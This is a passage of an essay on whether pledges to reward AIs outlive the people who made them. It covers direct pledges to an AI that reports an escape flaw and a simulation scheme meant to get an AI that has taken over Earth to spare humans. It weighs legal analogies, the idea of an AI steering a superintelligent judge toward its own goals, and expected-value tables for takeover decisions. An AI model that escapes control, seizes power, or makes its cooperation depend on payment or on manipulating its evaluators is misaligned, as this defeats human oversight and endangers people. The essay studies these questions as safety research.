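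The reply is convincing while some of the frightened people are still alive and own planets, which Matolcsi expected. When another commenter compared humans with crows, who might also have wanted their descendants to protect them, he answered that some of the people deciding would have lived through the danger themselves. After the last of them dies, Soares's objection becomes much stronger, because the scheme then depends on people caring about a danger they never faced, in worlds they can never visit.

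While negotiating the terms of a bet with Matolcsi, Soares did concede that an unaligned AI should be willing to take such a deal if the simulations were convincing enough. That makes it more important to know whether anyone would honour the deal.

### Why a direct pledge resembles a debt

Suppose a thousand people sign a pledge to give 1% of their wealth to any AI that has a real chance to seize power and instead reports the opportunity to its developers. An AI that knows of the pledge finds a flaw that would let it escape, and reports it. The developers fix the flaw, switch the AI off and store its weights. Eighty years later, when every signatory is dead, someone restarts the AI and it asks for its reward.

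Only the people who signed the pledge have died. The AI did what they asked, can say what they promised, and could release their successors from paying. Its position is therefore much like that of Paul, who lent Marian £5,000. Chief Justice Fyneux's reason for making Robert Penson's executors pay for the salmon also applies, because other people can give the AI exactly what the signatories would have given it.

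The AI may also have lost something by relying on the pledge. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, points out that an AI which admits to being misaligned invites its developers to modify it or hold it back. By admitting this, it may have given up its best chance of achieving what it wanted. Withholding its reward would be like keeping Paul's money.

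A freely offered reward can be owed even for not doing something terrible. One objection is that nobody should have to pay an AI for that, just as a burglar who finds a door unlocked and walks away has no claim on the household. Vattel said something similar about treaties in which one state merely agrees not to harm another. But if the household had put up a notice offering £100 to anyone who told them the door was unlocked, a burglar who told them would have earned the money, even if the notice was foolish. If he had instead demanded money for staying out, the household's promise to pay him wouldn't bind, because it was coerced. Successors should therefore ask whether the pledge was a free offer or a response to a threat.

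It may also be unclear which AI earned the reward. Transformer asks whether a person who makes a deal in one conversation is dealing with that conversation's copy of the model or with every copy. If ten thousand copies were running and one reported the flaw, the reward might be owed to that copy, to the model, or to a later model trained from it. The signatories could easily have settled this in the pledge, but eighty years later nobody can ask them what they meant.

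Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, thinks they can work whether or not AIs have inner experiences, since an AI need only respond to what people offer it. That is true of the incentive, but an obligation to pay may require more. If nothing can be good or bad for an AI, many philosophers will doubt that anyone can wrong it by failing to pay. A legal obligation is easier to justify, because companies own property and make contracts without being conscious. Salib and others think AIs should have similar rights, which would let the restarted AI sue.

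People have already kept a small promise of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some versions offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time when they offered one, and the researchers donated the $4,000. Offering money changed Claude's behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish. The researchers paid while everyone involved was alive, so the donation is little evidence about whether strangers would keep such a promise eighty years later.

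*Honorable AI* describes a bargain in which a powerful AI could collect its reward even if everyone who proposed the bargain had died, without depending on their successors. People would ask the AI to promise to prevent anyone from building a rival for a thousand years, and then to divide the universe into two roughly equal parts, take one, and leave the other to humans. The humans would have to rely on the AI's promise, and most of those who received it would presumably be dead long before the AI had to share anything.

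### Why a simulation pledge has nobody to complain

The simulated AIs that might earn Matolcsi's ten planets do not exist yet. If the pledgers' successors never run the simulations, no such AI will ever spare anyone or claim the reward. The successors could therefore abandon the pledge without refusing an AI that had already done its part, which they could not do in the direct case.

An AI that spares humans on the real Earth can't complain to anyone who could pay it, either. The humans it spared own at most one planet, which they keep only because the AI lets them. The civilization that was supposed to pay exists in another world, where people solved the problem and no AI took over.

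The scheme therefore rewards a different AI from the one whose mercy the pledgers need. It is as if Marian's poster had promised £500 to any actor who found a dog in a film about her street, hoping that her real neighbours would suspect they were being filmed. The poster might get the real dog home, but the neighbour who brought it back would have no claim to the money.

#### An offer that nobody accepted

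The pledge looks most like an offer. A simulated AI would accept it by sparing the humans, just as a finder would accept Marian's offer by finding her dog. In American law, though, the offer would have lapsed when the pledger died. Ricks's point that a death serves as a warning doesn't apply here, because the pledgers may still be alive in the world a simulated AI sees.

His worry that nobody may know about a dead person's offer applies better to these pledges, because people could easily overlook a post on an internet forum for a million years.

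If the successors do run the simulations, they make a promise of their own. Suppose that after Marian's death Leo finds her spare posters and puts them up himself. He now owes £500 to whoever finds the dog, because he has made the offer his own. Similarly, a civilization that builds a simulated world, puts Matolcsi's post in it and lets an AI act on the post has made that AI an offer. If the AI then spares the humans and the civilization refuses to reward it, the civilization breaks its own promise, even though it got the idea from the old pledge.

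#### A wish about other people's planets

A wish left in a will needs no acceptance, so the pledge may be more likely to bind as a wish than as a promise. Matolcsi and anyone who joined him wanted a certain fraction of the future's resources to go to certain AIs. A successor could carry this out as an executor carries out a will.

But people can leave only what they own, and nobody who made the pledge owned a planet. Yvonne's wish about the trust passed Brink's test because the money was hers to spend, but Matolcsi has no control over planets that people may settle in a million years. If he dies before he has any, his wish is like a will that leaves a cousin a car the will's author only hoped to buy. The author's survivors might still buy the cousin a car out of love.

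#### Evidence for an AI to read

Matolcsi said that he wrote his post mainly to give a future AI evidence that some humans would want to carry out the scheme. He expected the AI to think that whoever ran its simulation would have principles similar to his, not that he was running it himself.

Evidence of this kind need not be a promise. When Gazza told his barman that he would never move to Wagga Wagga, he gave good evidence of what he would do but took on no duty to do it. If the post is evidence about what civilizations like ours tend to do, a civilization that runs no simulations has made that evidence misleading but has broken no promise.

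### Who could be bound

Heirs are the obvious people to ask for payment. The argument that Leo should pay Marian's debts out of what he inherited applies well to the direct pledge. If a signatory owed the reporting AI £4,000 and died leaving £400,000 to a daughter, the daughter should pay the AI out of that money.

The argument gets weaker each time the money changes hands. After eighty years the daughter's children may have spent it or mixed it with their own earnings. They owe at most what they can trace to the signatory. People who inherited nothing from any signatory owe nothing on this ground, however rich they are.

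Heirs of people who made the simulation pledge might inherit the resources that the pledge was about. If Matolcsi received a share of the universe and left it to his children, they would have planets that he had publicly promised to use in a certain way. Even so, like the children of a Giving Pledge signatory, they would have a reason to respect their father's wishes but would hardly owe a debt, because no AI could tell them that the planets should have been its own.

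The clearest case of a pledge that binds after every individual pledger has died is one adopted by an institution, because the institution is still the same promisor. If a foundation had promised the reward to the reporting AI, it would owe the whole amount for as long as it existed and had the money.

It is less clear to whom a foundation would owe a simulation pledge. If the foundation made the promise to nobody outside it, its board can cancel the pledge, as a person can cancel a private resolution. Donors who gave money for the simulations might object, and so might an attorney general if the purpose was charitable. They could stop the board from spending the money on something else, but the board would owe that duty to the donors or the public. A court might also redirect the money if it thought simulating AI takeovers had become pointless.

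Unlike a state, humanity has no officials who can commit it, and some contributors to a forum can't commit everyone else. A treaty ratified by most governments would come much closer to committing humanity, and those governments could then tax people to pay for the reward, as they do for other old debts.

Without a treaty, the best argument is Madison's, that people who enjoy what the dead secured for them should carry out the terms attached to it. If the reporting AI prevented a takeover, everyone alive eighty years later has benefited, which gives them reason to be grateful and perhaps to make sure that somebody pays. But as Ruth's school fees showed, people can benefit from a bargain without being party to it.

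A successful civilization got nothing of this kind from simulated AIs, since no AI had taken over that civilization's world. In response, Matolcsi compares the scheme to insurance. Before anyone knows which civilizations will control their AIs, each has reason to agree that those that succeed will use some of their resources to save those that fail. The successful ones would then owe a premium even though they never needed to make a claim.

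People who buy house insurance and never have a fire still owe the premium because they signed a policy. Later generations of a successful civilization are not committed by a policy they never signed, even if signing it would have been wise. Thompson's appeal to consistency might bind them if they still expected other civilizations to rescue them. Once they are safe, they can stop expecting rescue, which puts them in the same position as the generation that makes no demands on its successors.

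The pledgers could also leave their pledges to an AI designed to carry out human commitments. It would resemble an executor who doesn't age. But an executor is bound partly because she agreed to act, and an AI built for the purpose would have had no chance to refuse. Its design might make it deliver the rewards reliably even if no one had shown that it ought to.

Such an AI could distribute a fund that the pledgers had actually set aside, but it would have no more right than a human executor to take planets from people who had promised nothing. The reward would again depend on later generations if they could overrule the AI. Building it so that nobody ever could would give the pledgers something like the perpetual vote that Lam thinks we should reject.

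Pledges carry a further risk when they are made to AIs that act mainly to get rewards. In a February 2026 article, Redwood Research considered promises that a later superintelligence would judge such an AI's behavior and reward it retroactively. It warned that the AI might then try to make the superintelligence share the AI's own goals, which would be like a will that let the main beneficiary choose the executor. The article separately discusses attempts to influence AIs by simulating them, under the name "anthropic capture".

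### Paying without being bound

Successors who owe nothing might still have good reasons to pay. In the direct case, one reason is that other AIs may be watching. Transformer reports that researchers often deceive AIs in safety tests, which gives AIs reason to doubt any offer. Paying the reporting AI, even eighty years late, would give later AIs some evidence that humans keep their promises, while refusing may make the next deal harder to strike. This extends Partridge's argument about respecting the dead by including AIs among those who need to rely on survivors.

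It supports the simulation pledge much less. AIs in other worlds can't observe whether the successors kept the pledge, and can only try to predict whether they will. The successors are therefore in much the same position as Smart after his rescue from the island, when nobody who had relied on his promise would ever learn what he did with the money.

Soares thinks that advanced civilizations might pay anyway, for reasons that have little to do with a commitment. He illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a man dying in the desert. A driver who can predict the man's behaviour will take him to town only if he is going to pay for the lift when they arrive. By the time he reaches the cash machine he is safe, and paying seems to gain him nothing. Soares would pay even if he had never promised to, because when he imagines not paying, he imagines the driver predicting this and leaving him to die.

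A civilization that reasoned like this might treat the worlds where it failed as part of what its choice affects, and give up resources to save the people in them. But Soares expects it to find better uses for its insurance budget than rescuing strangers. Greenblatt, who is more hopeful about such trades, thinks promising in advance matters only under narrow assumptions. People who care as much about other worlds as about their own can decide to give up the resources when the time comes. If either of them is right, the pledge itself matters little, and the deaths of the pledgers matter less than what their successors value.

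Someone who believes in posthumous harm can add that it would be bad for the dead pledgers if nobody carried out the scheme. This is a weak reason to carry it out if they wanted the scheme only to save their families, because in a successful world their families were already safe.

Successors also have reasons to refuse. The simulations would contain societies in the middle of an AI takeover, and if the simulated people were conscious, many of them might suffer terribly. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to be actors or beings without consciousness. If that proved impossible, he would want to give them an afterlife good enough to make them glad to have existed. He also wants every simulated AI to end up content to have been created, even if it fails the test. Successors who couldn't guarantee this would have a good reason to let the pledge lapse. Thompson's requirement that demands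 on successors be morally reasonable would excuse them, even if the pledge otherwise bound them.

### How likely payment has to be

An AI deciding whether to spare the humans needs to estimate how likely the reward is. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the probability that it is in a simulation of the kind Matolcsi describes. Let *h* be the chance that the civilization running the simulation gives the promised reward, *R* the size of the reward, and *C* what the AI loses by sparing the Earth if the Earth is real. Assume that the AI gains nothing by refusing to spare the humans in a simulation.

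If it spares the humans, its expected gain is *phR* and its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. It therefore does better by sparing them if

*h* > (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pR*).

With Matolcsi's reward of ten planets and a cost of one, the required chance of payment is as follows.

| Probability of being in such a simulation (*p*) | Chance of payment must exceed (*h*) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
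| 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 9.9, which is impossible |

An AI that thinks it is as likely as not to be in a simulation should spare the humans even if it expects most civilizations to break their pledges. If it puts the probability of being in a simulation at one in ten, it needs to be almost sure of being rewarded. At one in eleven or below, even a certain reward is not enough, though a larger one could be. If the reward were a thousand planets, an AI that put the probability at one in a hundred would need only about a 10% chance of receiving it.

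An AI might lose far more than one planet by keeping the Earth habitable. If it wanted to settle the universe quickly, doing so could delay it while distant galaxies move out of reach. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year's delay loses about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. Allowing for rival aliens, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than a hundred-millionth. He thinks enough people would contribute to offer such an AI a ten-millionth, which is still ten times the loss, so the figures in the table stay the same. But successors who kept strictly to the ten planets Matolcsi first mentioned would offer this AI far too little.

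#### Why the two probabilities are connected

An AI probably couldn't estimate *p* and *h* separately, although the table treats them as if it could. Successors who abandoned the pledge would probably run no simulations at all, rather than run them and then withhold the reward. The few civilizations that did run them would nearly always give the reward, so *h* would be close to 1, and a general failure to keep the pledge would mean a low *p*.

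Suppose that, of a hundred civilizations like ours, fifty lose control to an unaligned AI and fifty keep control. Each civilization that keeps control and honors the pledge runs two simulations in which an AI takes over, and gives the AI ten planets whenever it spares the humans. An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether its takeover is real or simulated.

| Successful civilizations that keep the pledge | Simulated takeovers | Real takeovers | *p* | Does sparing the humans pay? |
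|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 0.29 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 50 | 0.11 | Only just |
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 0.07 | No |

On these figures, the scheme works even if only three civilizations in fifty keep the pledge. If only two did, they could make up for the others by running fifty simulations each, which would bring *p* back to 0.67, but they would then owe up to a thousand planets in total. They could get the same effect by running fewer simulations and giving a larger reward for each. Matolcsi accepts that an AI that maximises its expected gain would be indifferent between the two, but he prefers many simulations in case the AI cares more about the probability that it is in one.

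Other things could lower *p*, however faithful the successors were. Soares suspects that whether a civilization controls its AI is largely settled well before the end. If so, versions of our world that succeed from here might be vanishingly rare. In his example, success needs 75 further coincidences, each as likely as a coin landing heads, so the chance is one in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 38 billion trillion. He thinks the survivors would then struggle to buy the others a single star even if they offered everything they had. Matolcsi replies that any civilization similar enough to have had the same idea could pay, not just versions of us that separated at the last minute. This includes a civilization whose history diverged from ours two centuries ago.

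Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. It could fill them with young AIs that pursue their own goals and come to no harm, which would give any AI unsure whether it was in a simulation less reason to behave well. Matolcsi answered that the reward, not the simulation, would take most of the resources. He thinks an AI that values every planet equally would not offer a larger reward than people who would give up many planets to save one Earth.

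That answer again assumes that such people will exist. An AI that took over next year might find the names of everyone who had made the pledge and have good evidence that they were sincere. But if it expected them all to die before anyone could settle another planet, it would have to estimate how many planets their successors would give up to keep a promise made by people they had never met.
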